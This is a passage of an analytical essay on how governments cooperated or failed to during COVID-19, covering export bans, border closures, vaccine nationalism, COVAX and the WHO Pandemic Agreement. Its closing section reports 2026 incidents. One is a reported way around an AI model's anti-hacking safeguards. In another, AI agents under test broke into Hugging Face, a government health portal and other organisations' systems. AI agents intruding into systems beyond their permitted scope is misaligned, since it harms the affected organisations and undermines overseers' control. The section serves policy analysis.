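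Estimates of how long the remaining restrictions lasted differ. Evenett found that medical export curbs peaked at 147 in April 2020 and that 100 were still in force when he wrote in 2021. He forecast that 99 would remain at the end of that year. The WTO figures in The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Unrepealed trade restrictive measures worth $1.5tr imposed on world imports* are much lower. Of 117 export restrictions, governments had repealed 59 percent by mid-October 2021, and 45 remained. A year later 27 were left, according to Freight News' *Export restrictions outpace import restrictions in latest WTO report*. Part of the gap probably comes from measures with no announced end, which made up 284 of the 645 medical and food measures in the Global Trade Alert database. Evenett's forecast relied on known end dates, so it would have missed later repeals, while the WTO depends heavily on what governments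 tell it. Both counts show that many emergency measures remained long after masks had become plentiful.

### The bans inside the European Union

On 4 March 2020 Germany banned exports of masks, gloves and protective clothing to all countries, including its EU partners (Allen & Overy, *Germany lifts Covid-19 prompted export ban for personal protective equipment*). France requisitioned all masks made in the country, and the Czech Republic stopped exports of disinfectant. Italy, which had Europe's worst outbreak, could not buy freely from its neighbours, even though the single market had existed since 1993. At a crisis meeting that week, the Dutch minister for medical care called for solidarity "especially within the EU" (Medical Xpress, 2020). The European Commission told ministers in a letter that such bans were "not acceptable" and were provoking countermeasures.

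Germany began to allow some exports to other EU members on 12 March. Three days later, the European Commission required companies to get permission before sending protective equipment outside the EU, and it promised to buy supplies jointly for member states. A second Medical Xpress (2020) report says that Germany and France had agreed to allow exports to Italy. Germany then lifted its ban, and France withdrew its own on 23 March, according to Reed Smith's *The EU's response to COVID-19* (2020). The EU-wide rule expired on 26 May (WorldECR, *EU ends restrictions on PPE exports*, 2020).

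The German ban lasted about two weeks, until 19 March, and the French one about three, although Belgian and Italian restrictions lasted much longer, according to Global Trade Alert data. The speed of the reversal suggests an assurance game. Germany and France gave up their bans once they had some confidence that supplies would not leak out through a neighbour. But the Commission could take member states to court for breaking single market rules, so the threat of penalties may also have helped end the bans.

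The solution also moved the export barrier to the EU's outer border. The Central African Republic had bought all its protective spectacles and visors from EU suppliers, but it had no vote in EU decisions. EU members could reassure one another partly because countries like this one bore the burden.

### How one ban leads to the next

Export bans spread partly through prices. Suppose exporters sell 100 million masks a week on the world market, and one country that supplies 10 million of them bans exports. Hospitals need masks almost whatever they cost, so demand responds weakly to price. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand. If it is 0.2, a price increase of 1 percent reduces the quantity buyers want by only 0.2 percent. Buyers now have to make do with 10 percent less, and the price rises until they want no more than that:

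price increase = fall in supply ÷ elasticity = 10% ÷ 0.2 = 50%

A box that cost $10 now costs about $15. The formula is a rule of thumb for small changes. If the elasticity stayed at 0.2 all along the demand curve, the price would rise by 69 percent instead of about 50. The formula also assumes that no factory can raise its output, which was roughly true for the first few weeks.

Manufacturers in a second exporting country, which has not yet restricted exports, can now get $15 abroad, so its own hospitals must pay $15 or lose their supplies. An export ban would bring the price at home back down. If this country also supplied 10 million masks, its ban would take the total loss of supply to 20 percent and the world price to about $20, which would put even more pressure on a third exporter to impose a ban. Each government may be acting sensibly on its own account, but the WTO points out that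 they can still lose, because a low price at home gives local factories less reason to expand and smugglers more reason to take masks out of the country.

The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that trade measures caused about 45 percent of the rise in the world price of rice and about 30 percent of the rise in wheat during the food crisis of 2006–08. These figures include the effect of importing countries cutting tariffs to keep food affordable, which added to demand just as exporters were reducing supply. If exporters and importers insulate their markets to the same degree, no country's domestic price ends up lower than if none of them had intervened.

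Evenett and colleagues applied the same formula to the pandemic and got smaller effects. Export bans covered 40 percent of world trade in protective equipment, yet the estimated price increase was 17.7 percent for the equipment as a whole and 22.2 percent for masks. With an elasticity of 0.2, losing 40 percent of supply would have tripled the price. Their estimates were lower because they took their elasticities from a study of ordinary trade, when buyers can usually turn to another supplier, and in March 2020 buyers often could not. The World Health Organization (WHO) said that month that surgical masks had already become six times as expensive, though much of this must have come from the surge in demand.

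It is harder to show that governments copied one another. Restrictions rose with infections, so 80 governments might have responded separately to the same danger, and Evenett and colleagues leave the question of herding to later research. The Commission's complaint about countermeasures is direct evidence that some governments were reacting to their neighbours. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warned that even countries with their own factories often needed imported parts, so that "you are also your neighbour's neighbour". It thought governments would refrain from export restrictions only if they were sure world markets would supply them.

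### Closed borders and the health regulations

Governments also imposed travel restrictions, which were already subject to binding rules. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, which all WHO members have accepted, a country that detects a dangerous outbreak must report it quickly, and in return other countries should not impose needless limits on travel and trade with it. Article 43 allows governments to go further than the WHO advises, but their measures must rest on scientific evidence and be no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives, and governments must report them promptly. The regulations provide no penalties. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern*, a study of these measures, says the criteria proved "somewhat malleable" because the evidence was thin and changing fast.

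The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and recommended no travel or trade restrictions. It said in *Key considerations for repatriation and quarantine of travellers* (2020) that such restrictions might be justified at the very beginning of an outbreak, but the WHO (2020) was still advising against them in a situation report on 28 February.

Few governments listened. Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* that over 60 percent of WHO members had adopted some travel measure before the emergency declaration, and all of them had by 18 March. Many early measures were only temperature checks, but by the end of the year 56 percent of members had fully closed at least one of their land, sea or air borders. In the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola outbreak, only a quarter to a third of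 countries had adopted any travel measures.

*The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) describes how little weight Oman's government gave to WHO advice. On 3 February, Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official, told a government committee that the WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after he left the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China.

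Low-income countries were the most likely to close their borders. Almost 80 percent did so at some point, compared with about 40 percent of high-income countries. Low-income countries were also slow to get tests, and Grépin and colleagues suggest that closing borders may have been a last resort for governments that could not screen or quarantine travellers.

Shiraef, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?*, compared how new reported infections changed over the following weeks in similar countries that did and did not close their borders, accounting for domestic lockdowns. They found no sign that closing borders slowed the virus, even for islands, but found that lockdowns did. Most closures came in March 2020, when the virus was already circulating inside the country, and nearly all of them had exceptions.

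An average like this can still include a few successes. New Zealand closed its border early, enforced strict quarantine and had very few deaths until most of its people were vaccinated. Grépin and colleagues also note that later research supports quarantine with testing if governments apply it early and to all travellers. So the WHO's advice was probably too sweeping, but most of the restrictions governments imposed against it came too late to do much good.

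### The race to buy vaccines

Rich governments began buying vaccines before anyone knew which would work. In May 2020 the United States launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to build production lines during trials and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan signed similar contracts. Each buyer ordered several vaccines in case some failed. In *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access*, Anthony So and Joshua Woo (2020) found that buyers had reserved 7.48 billion doses by mid-November, 51 percent of them for high-income countries with 14 percent of the world's people.

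The United States had no formal ban on vaccine exports, but its contracts with manufacturers had much the same effect for foreign buyers. The contracts had priority ratings under the Defense Production Act of 1950, so companies had to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. The ratings also applied to firms that made filters, bags and other supplies. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, publicly asked President Joe Biden to let raw materials leave the United States. American factories had exported very few doses by then. The main exception was a loan to Mexico and Canada of about four million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which American regulators had not authorised.

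The EU exported far more vaccine, and resented delays in its own deliveries. In January 2021 AstraZeneca said it would supply only a fraction of the doses the EU expected that quarter. At the end of the month the Commission began requiring authorisation for vaccine exports, with exemptions for poorer countries. In early March Italy used the rule to block 250,700 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. The Italian government argued that its own people were short of vaccine and that Australia, which had hardly any infections, was not a vulnerable country. By late March the EU had approved about 380 export requests and refused only that one.

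The Commission then threatened tougher action against countries that bought vaccines from the EU without exporting in return, chiefly Britain. British clinics were using Pfizer vaccine made in Belgium, which contained fatty molecules from a factory in Yorkshire. If the EU had banned exports entirely, Britain might have withheld those molecules, which would have left the EU with less vaccine too. This mutual dependence may have kept the dispute from going further.

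India's halt to vaccine exports did much more damage. The Serum Institute made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence, and by late March 2021 India had sent more than 60 million doses abroad. A huge wave of infections then filled Indian hospitals, and the government stopped almost all exports until the autumn without ever announcing a formal ban.

In *Full trade recovery at risk without equitable vaccine roll-out* (July 2021), the WTO praised its members for showing restraint between mid-October 2020 and mid-May 2021. That was fair for trade as a whole, but the same months included the EU's authorisation rule for vaccine exports and India's halt on them. Mask production had caught up with demand, so governments had largely stopped competing for masks, but they competed for vaccines because those were still in short supply.

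### COVAX

The WHO, the vaccine fund Gavi and the vaccine research funder CEPI set up COVAX in 2020 to avoid this competition by buying vaccines for the whole world. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. Countries would receive doses in proportion to their populations, and none would get more until every country could vaccinate 20 percent of its people, roughly the health workers and those at highest risk.

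COVAX was supposed to work as insurance. A government that bet on a single vaccine might end up with nothing, whereas COVAX would hold a wide range and share out whichever ones succeeded. This appealed to middle-income countries without much bargaining power. But the United States, Britain and the EU could afford their own range of vaccines. Once they had signed private contracts, they had little reason to wait for the common supply, and they had already reserved the earliest doses. COVAX could have bargained for everyone if the largest buyers had ordered only through it, but instead it had to compete with its own donors for vaccines.

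COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about 900 million, more than half of them in the last three months. Its first delivery, 600,000 doses, reached Ghana on 24 February. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most adults in rich countries were fully vaccinated and many were getting boosters.

COVAX was short of vaccines partly because donors had given only $2.4 billion for poorer countries by the end of 2020, too little and too late to reserve early production. It also relied heavily on the Serum Institute, so India's halt to exports removed its main source of supply when it had hardly any other. Donated doses later filled some of the gap, but many arrived close to their expiry date. UNICEF, which handled deliveries, said that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses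 in December 2021. Some of those countries also lacked the refrigerators and staff to use vaccines quickly.

### Deaths from unequal distribution

Estimates of how many lives were lost because of this come from models, and they measure different things. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories. They estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the first year. They also estimated that there would have been about 599,300 fewer deaths if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its people by the end of 2021.

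This result depends on the strong assumptions that the extra doses would not be taken from other countries and that people would be just as careful with more vaccination as they were without it. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so the model used estimates of how many more people died there than in a normal year. If those estimates are too high or too low, the estimate of lives saved is too.

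In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic*, Sam Moore and colleagues (2022) estimate that about 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 if governments had shared existing doses more equally. Infections would have risen in rich countries, but if those countries had also lifted their restrictions more slowly, the number of lives saved could have reached 3.8 million. Neither figure is precise, because the estimate nearly triples with one assumption about how long voters in rich countries would have accepted restrictions to protect people elsewhere.

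Both models also leave out how politics affected vaccine supply. Watson and colleagues add doses without considering who would have paid for them, and Moore and colleagues assume that just as many doses would have existed under fairer rules. The latter assumption is doubtful if governments paid for factories mainly because they expected to get doses first.

### The case for putting citizens first

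Governments have special duties to their own people. Voters elect them and pay taxes partly for protection in an emergency, and few would accept a health minister who sent vaccines abroad while local hospitals overflowed. India in April 2021 is the hardest case for critics of vaccine nationalism. COVAX depended on its exports, but Indian patients were dying for lack of oxygen.

National funding also created much of the vaccine supply. Moderna's vaccine relied on American public money for both research and orders, and Germany gave BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, €375 million. Governments paid before the trials finished, a risk that companies would probably not have taken on the same scale. Everyone who was later vaccinated benefited from the extra factories. Selfish orders for vaccines were therefore less harmful than export bans on masks, which added nothing to production.

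These arguments justify some priority, but they do not establish how much. In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism*, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2021) proposed that a government may keep vaccines for its residents until the risk of dying from COVID-19 has fallen to that of a bad influenza season, and must then share. They did not think that paying for the research gave a country a right to more. By their standard, it was easy to defend vaccinating elderly people in Milan before anyone in Australia, but much harder to defend giving third doses to healthy young adults in late 2021 while nurses in poor countries waited for a first one.

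Governments could also have made the choice less painful by paying for more factories. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues, 2021) estimated that additional capacity would be worth between $576 and $989 for each person it could vaccinate in a year. Vaccines were selling for about $6 to $40 per person. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have gained from building more capacity than it did, because a larger supply would have let it vaccinate them sooner.

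### What governments and scientists did share

Scientists cooperated much better than health ministries. On 11 January 2020 a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the virus's genome online through an Australian colleague, without waiting for official permission. The Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". Researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design by 13 January, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. By the end of 2021, laboratories around the world had shared more than five million genomes of the virus through the GISAID database.

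Doctors also ran trials across borders. The WHO's Solidarity trial tested possible treatments in hospitals in about 30 countries and found that several popular drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, had little or no effect. In June 2020, British researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals everywhere could start using it at once.

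The Shanghai team could share the genome sequence, a public good, without giving up any supplies. Sharing a vaccine recipe does not use it up either, but the recipes were worth a great deal of money, so scarcity alone does not explain what people shared. When India and South Africa proposed in October 2020 that WTO members suspend patents on COVID-19 products, the EU, Britain and Switzerland resisted. Companies argued that patents mattered less than trained staff and raw materials, which were indeed scarce.

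In the first weeks after the emergency declaration of 30 January 2020, governments almost everywhere pulled back from cooperation. Two years later, they had lifted many export bans, COVAX had a shared fund and a system for allocating doses, and the EU states that had withheld masks from one another were borrowing together to pay for their recovery. But the bargain behind the health regulations was weaker than before, and *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes it as "broken yet again".

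In late November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant and told the world within days. Britain, the EU and the United States quickly restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the restrictions to punishing the country for its skill at genetic sequencing. The same week, the WHO's members met in a special session and agreed to negotiate a treaty on pandemics.

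## Institutions built out of the pandemic, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020 Germany blocked shipments of masks to Italy. Four months later it agreed to borrow hundreds of billions of euros jointly with Italy and the rest of the European Union. The worldwide effort went far more slowly. WHO members adopted a treaty on pandemics in May 2025, but as of December 2026 no government can sign it because the members have not agreed on its most important part.

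### Shared debt in the European Union

The first attempt at shared borrowing failed. On 25 March 2020 the leaders of nine countries, including France, Italy and Spain, called for common European debt, and Germany and the Netherlands were among those that refused. Both had resisted the same idea during the euro crisis of 2010–12, fearing that their taxpayers would have to pay for governments that had borrowed too much.

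In May 2020 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, changed her mind and joined the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in proposing that the European Commission borrow €500 billion and distribute it as grants. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden wanted loans instead. After four days of talks in July, EU leaders agreed on €750 billion in 2018 prices (about €807 billion in current prices), with €390 billion in grants and €360 billion in loans.

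The Commission sells the bonds and pays governments in instalments, after checking that they have carried out agreed reforms and investments. Countries repay their own loans, while the EU uses its budget to repay what it borrowed for grants and must finish by 2058. Members pay into that budget roughly in line with their income, but most of the grants went to poorer or harder-hit countries. Germany contributes about a quarter of the budget and got about 8 percent of the main grants.

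Several things had changed since the euro crisis. Governments could not blame the pandemic on Italy's budget, and German manufacturers needed customers and suppliers in the countries in trouble. Britain, which had usually opposed a larger EU budget, had left in January 2020. The governments that preferred loans received larger rebates on their contributions in return, and a promise that the fund would be a one-off. The EU already had a budget, a good credit rating and a treaty article on aid to members in exceptional difficulty, so it did not need a new treaty. All 27 members still had to approve higher limits on their contributions, which took until May 2021.

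The recovery fund is the largest institution so far in this comparison that states built quickly without a war or a victor. It would be hard to copy because few other groups of countries share a court, a parliament and a budget. The European Court of Auditors has also complained that the Commission pays for completed steps and knows too little about what they cost or achieved. Payments from the main part of the fund end on 31 December 2026, but EU governments have used the same method again since the emergency. In 2025 they agreed to borrow €150 billion to lend for defence and later €90 billion to lend to Ukraine.

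### Buying vaccines together

In June 2020 Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands began negotiating with AstraZeneca on their own. Smaller EU members worried about being left behind, and the European Commission took over. It signed advance contracts for all 27 countries. The countries promised not to negotiate separately with the same companies, and each could buy doses in proportion to its population. The legal model was a 2014 joint purchasing agreement that the EU had drawn up after the 2009 influenza pandemic.

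The Court of Auditors reported that by November 2021 the Commission had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion vaccine doses, about ten for each resident. The auditors also found that the Commission had started procurement later than Britain and the United States, and that most contracts had few provisions for late deliveries. The Commission would not give them records of its president's part in the early talks on the largest contract, with Pfizer.

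Joint purchasing stopped EU members from outbidding one another, and Malta got vaccines on the same terms as Germany. But the EU also practised vaccine nationalism through this new institution. Joint purchasing did nothing for countries outside the EU, which now had to compete with one very large buyer.

### Health regulations that bind by default

WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a new agreement, and in 2022 to revise the International Health Regulations, which many governments had ignored when they closed their borders. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, adopted the revision first, in June 2024, and it took effect in September 2025.

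This was easier because changes to the regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States and Italy were among the few that rejected the 2024 changes.

The main addition to the regulations is a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". Under its definition, which WHO (2025) also uses in the resolution that adopted the new agreement, a disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, disrupting society or trade, and in need of rapid coordinated action. A high risk of the first three is enough, so the WHO can declare an emergency before hospitals are full. The revised regulations also set up a committee of members to help with implementation and a financial mechanism to identify funding. They still contain no penalties for needless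 travel restrictions.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank opened in 2022, pays for laboratories and disease surveillance in poorer countries. Early pledges came to about $2 billion, while the WHO and the World Bank had estimated the gap in international funding for pandemic preparedness at about $10 billion a year.

### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

Governments approved the WHO Pandemic Agreement twice, so accounts of its adoption differ. Slovakia insisted on a vote in committee, which People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, reports as 124 to none with 11 abstentions. Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran were among those that abstained. The full Assembly approved the text without a vote the next day, 20 May 2025, and WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) describes adoption by consensus.

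The text, available in The World and Japan Database (2025), requires governments to plan how to prevent and detect outbreaks, strengthen their health systems and medicines regulators, and report what they have done. Governments must also have a policy on what to ask of companies and laboratories in return for public research money, such as affordable prices or licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

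Most of these duties come with qualifications such as "as appropriate" or "subject to available resources". Governments promise to promote the transfer of technology "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides consent. A future body will help countries comply, but it must be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations.

The qualifications were partly a response to a dispute about money. The United States and the EU wanted strong duties on disease surveillance, according to a briefing by the Global Health Technologies Coalition, an American advocacy group (GHTC, 2025). African governments objected to the cost. Poorer countries asked for funds to carry out the new duties, but the final text did not fully meet that request.

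On export restrictions, the parties "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary". G20 trade ministers used the same four words in March 2020, while restrictions were multiplying. The clause sets no time limit, requires no notice to buyers and has no exemption for countries without factories of their own. It adds nothing to the WTO rules that permitted most of the 2020 export bans.

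The rules on vaccines are much more specific. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would make 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they leave the factory. It would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest to the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for different companies. It could sell the other 80 percent of its output to anyone. The WHO would distribute its share according to risk and need.

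This could have made a large difference in 2021. Health workers gave more than 9 billion doses worldwide by the end of that year, and a fifth of that is about 1.8 billion, about twice what COVAX delivered. Poor countries would also have received doses steadily instead of mostly in the last three months.

### The unfinished annex

Companies would accept these terms in exchange for access to dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. The idea comes from a dispute over bird flu. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to WHO laboratories after learning that a company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesia would have struggled to afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with an influenza framework that requires manufacturers using the samples to sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in a pandemic. The Pandemic Agreement would extend this arrangement to other diseases,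 but negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing.

As with the Baruch Plan, neither side wants to go first. A country that hands over a new virus has no guarantee of vaccines later, and a company that promises vaccines in advance does not know what it will need or be able to make. The agreement therefore puts virus sharing and vaccine sharing "on an equal footing" and requires every part of the system to start at the same time, which means a single unresolved dispute can delay the whole system.

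The main dispute is about contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 countries, most of them developing, submitted draft standard contracts (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). They want users of pathogens to accept enforceable duties from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing the same terms on everyone, even in the earliest research, would slow scientists, burden small firms and encourage users to bypass the system.

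Genetic sequences make this harder, because a company may not need a physical sample. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from the published genome, so it would have owed nothing under a system that covered only samples. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want to let users see sequences anonymously, which would leave the WHO unable to tell who owes what. But open publication was one of the few things that worked well in January 2020, and requiring laboratories to register first could cause delays when speed matters most.

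By July 2026 there were two rival designs. The African governments' version would let countries keep control of the samples and raw data they supply. The EU's would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Buder finds a good deal of common ground, since both include binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, and permanent labels for tracing a sequence to its source.

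The Assembly had meant to approve the annex in May 2026 but gave negotiators another year. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the eighth round in September called for contracts. Delegates were still discussing which pathogens to include, and some told Third World Network that they saw no reason to hurry. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the talks as calm but slow. The ninth round ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. Three more sessions will follow between January and March 2027, and governments hope to finish by the Assembly in May.

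The agreement does not open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, so no country has signed or ratified it. It will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it does not require those countries to hold a minimum market share, so 60 countries with no vaccine factories could bring it into force.

### Departures and a smaller budget

Donald Trump gave notice of American withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and ordered his diplomats to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. A year later the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that the country had left, citing the organisation's "mishandling" of COVID-19 (*United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). Rubio and Kennedy said the departure freed the United States from the WHO's constraints (*Joint Statement*, 2026).

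It is less clear whether the United States has legally left the WHO. The WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal, but the United States joined in 1948 on the condition that it could leave after giving a year's notice and paying its dues for the current year. It gave notice but still owes about $280 million, and Georgetown University professors Lawrence Gostin and Sam Halabi argue in Al-Ittihad's *«الصحة العالمية» وسياسة «الباب المفتوح»* that it therefore remains a member. The World Health Assembly has never accepted the withdrawal. In May 2026 it decided to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt is still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Gostin and Halabi think this is wise, because a later president could bring the country back by paying the arrears, without reapplying.

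Argentina says it also left, on 17 March 2026. The Assembly deleted a line in a draft decision that would have recognised the exit, and resolved to take no further action for now, according to La Nación's *Ninguna otra medida*. Members did not want to set a precedent. In October, 153 countries voted for a UN declaration on pandemics, and only the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it (The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026)). The vote shows how isolated the three governments are, but the declaration is not binding and creates no institution.

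The loss of American money has had more immediate effects. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and about $1.7 billion of that was still unfunded when members approved it in May 2025, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. The article compares this budget with $6.8 billion for 2024–25, but the comparison probably exaggerates the cut because the earlier figure includes polio eradication and emergency appeals. The remaining members agreed to raise their fees by 20 percent, which should bring in an extra $90 million a year, much less than the United States used to give. Think Global Health reports that the United States was responsible for three-quarters of the unpaid fees for 2025, and 46 other members had not paid in full either.

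### Whether the rules would have changed 2020 and 2021

Suppose the amended regulations and the Pandemic Agreement had both been in force in January 2020, with an annex like the one planned and every country taking part.

| What governments did | What the new rules require | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| Banned exports of masks | Recognise that such measures should be limited and temporary | Very little |
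| Closed borders against WHO advice | Much the same duties as before | Very little |
| Reserved most of the early vaccines | Consider setting some aside for countries in difficulty | Small |
| Kept purchase contracts secret | Try to publish the relevant terms | Small |
| Donated doses close to their expiry date | Try to give doses with enough shelf life | Moderate |
| Left COVAX waiting for supplies | Manufacturers owe the WHO a share of production | Potentially large |

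The last row depends on governments allowing exports, which manufacturers do not control. A contract with a company doesn't bind the government of the country where its factories are, as COVAX found when India stopped exports in spring 2021. Under the agreement, the annex should "facilitate" exports of vaccines. Negotiators might do more good by turning this into a duty to let the WHO's share leave the country than by raising the percentage, though that would be a lot to ask of a government in India's position that spring. The United States does not plan to join, so it could also use the Defense Production Act again to put its own orders first.

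Defenders answer that the agreement tackles scarcity, which caused much of the conflict. Governments promise to support vaccine production in more regions, and a country with a factory nearby depends less on exporters' goodwill. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, called the adoption "historic" in Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over ‘Historic’ World Health Assembly*, and a supporter quoted in CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* described it as "a spot of light" in a dark time for cooperation. Notably, many governments agreed on a text even after the WHO's largest donor had walked out.

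Some critics think the agreement goes too far and others think it does too little. Its text gives little support to the American complaint about lost freedom, since Article 22 denies the WHO any power to impose lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. The criticism that it does too little is stronger. Health Action International, which campaigns for access to medicines, welcomed the agreement but worried that some governments were already questioning its legal status. In an essay on warning shots, The Option Space calls it the first legally binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness, but notes that nobody can directly enforce it. No country can ratify the agreement yet, so calling it binding is also premature.

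By the tests used for the other cases, the EU recovery fund easily qualifies because it has binding duties, shared money and checks on spending. The amended health regulations also qualify, though they hardly address the conduct that did the most damage. The Pandemic Agreement does not qualify yet. At the two-year mark in early 2022, the EU was already paying out money, while WHO members had only decided to negotiate. The ten-year assessment cannot be made until 2030.

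The ozone treaties give supporters of the pandemic agreement some reason for patience. The Vienna Convention was also incomplete when governments adopted it in 1985, and they added controls on CFCs two years later. But countries could sign and ratify the convention while they argued about the controls, whereas the argument over the annex is holding up the whole pandemic agreement. If a pandemic begins before governments settle the annex, they will have only the Assembly's request to follow the agreement voluntarily.

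## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

While WHO members argued over the pandemic annex, governments faced a series of AI incidents. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using two American AI models, and in July AI systems under test at one company broke into another company. By late November governments had discussed the danger at the UN Security Council, in a new US-China dialogue and at two summits, but these meetings had produced no binding agreement. The incidents did far less harm than a pandemic or a bank panic, so governments might act differently in a larger crisis.

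### The June directive

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, made by the American company Anthropic. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to a smaller group of users, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

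The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the fuller explanation comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in defending its product.

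CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access as well. The government relented in stages. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) mentions a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before the end of June. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to offer either model to foreigners, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which does not explain what had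 changed.

The directive was an export restriction under the definition used for the earlier cases because it kept a service from foreign buyers. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. It lasted 18 days, about as long as Germany's ban on mask exports in 2020. Unlike with masks, however, one buyer's use of Fable 5 did not leave less for others, except by taking up computing capacity. The order was apparently meant to prevent misuse, so it was closer to a control on weapons exports than to hoarding.

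Nationality was an odd basis for the rule, because any way around the safeguards would have worked for American criminals too. The government may have chosen export law simply because it could apply that law the same day. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process for doing so.

Few other governments had a comparable model to withhold, so matching bans of the kind that spread in 2020 were unlikely. But the order gave foreign customers a reason to worry about relying on American systems. In September the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the UN General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The report does not connect his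 remarks to the June order, and France had commercial reasons to want its own models anyway.

### The July intrusion and later disclosures

The best-known incident of the year came in July, a month after the directive. During one of OpenAI's internal tests, nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) running on the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software, and Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' systems during similar tests. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent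 had breached a government health data portal, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel* by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. The Australian case is the most relevant to relations between states, because an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's system.

### What governments put in writing

Most of the international response came in September and November. None of the events below created a legal duty, so they differ mainly in what governments or UN bodies wrote down and what happened next.

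| Event in 2026 | What is written down | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
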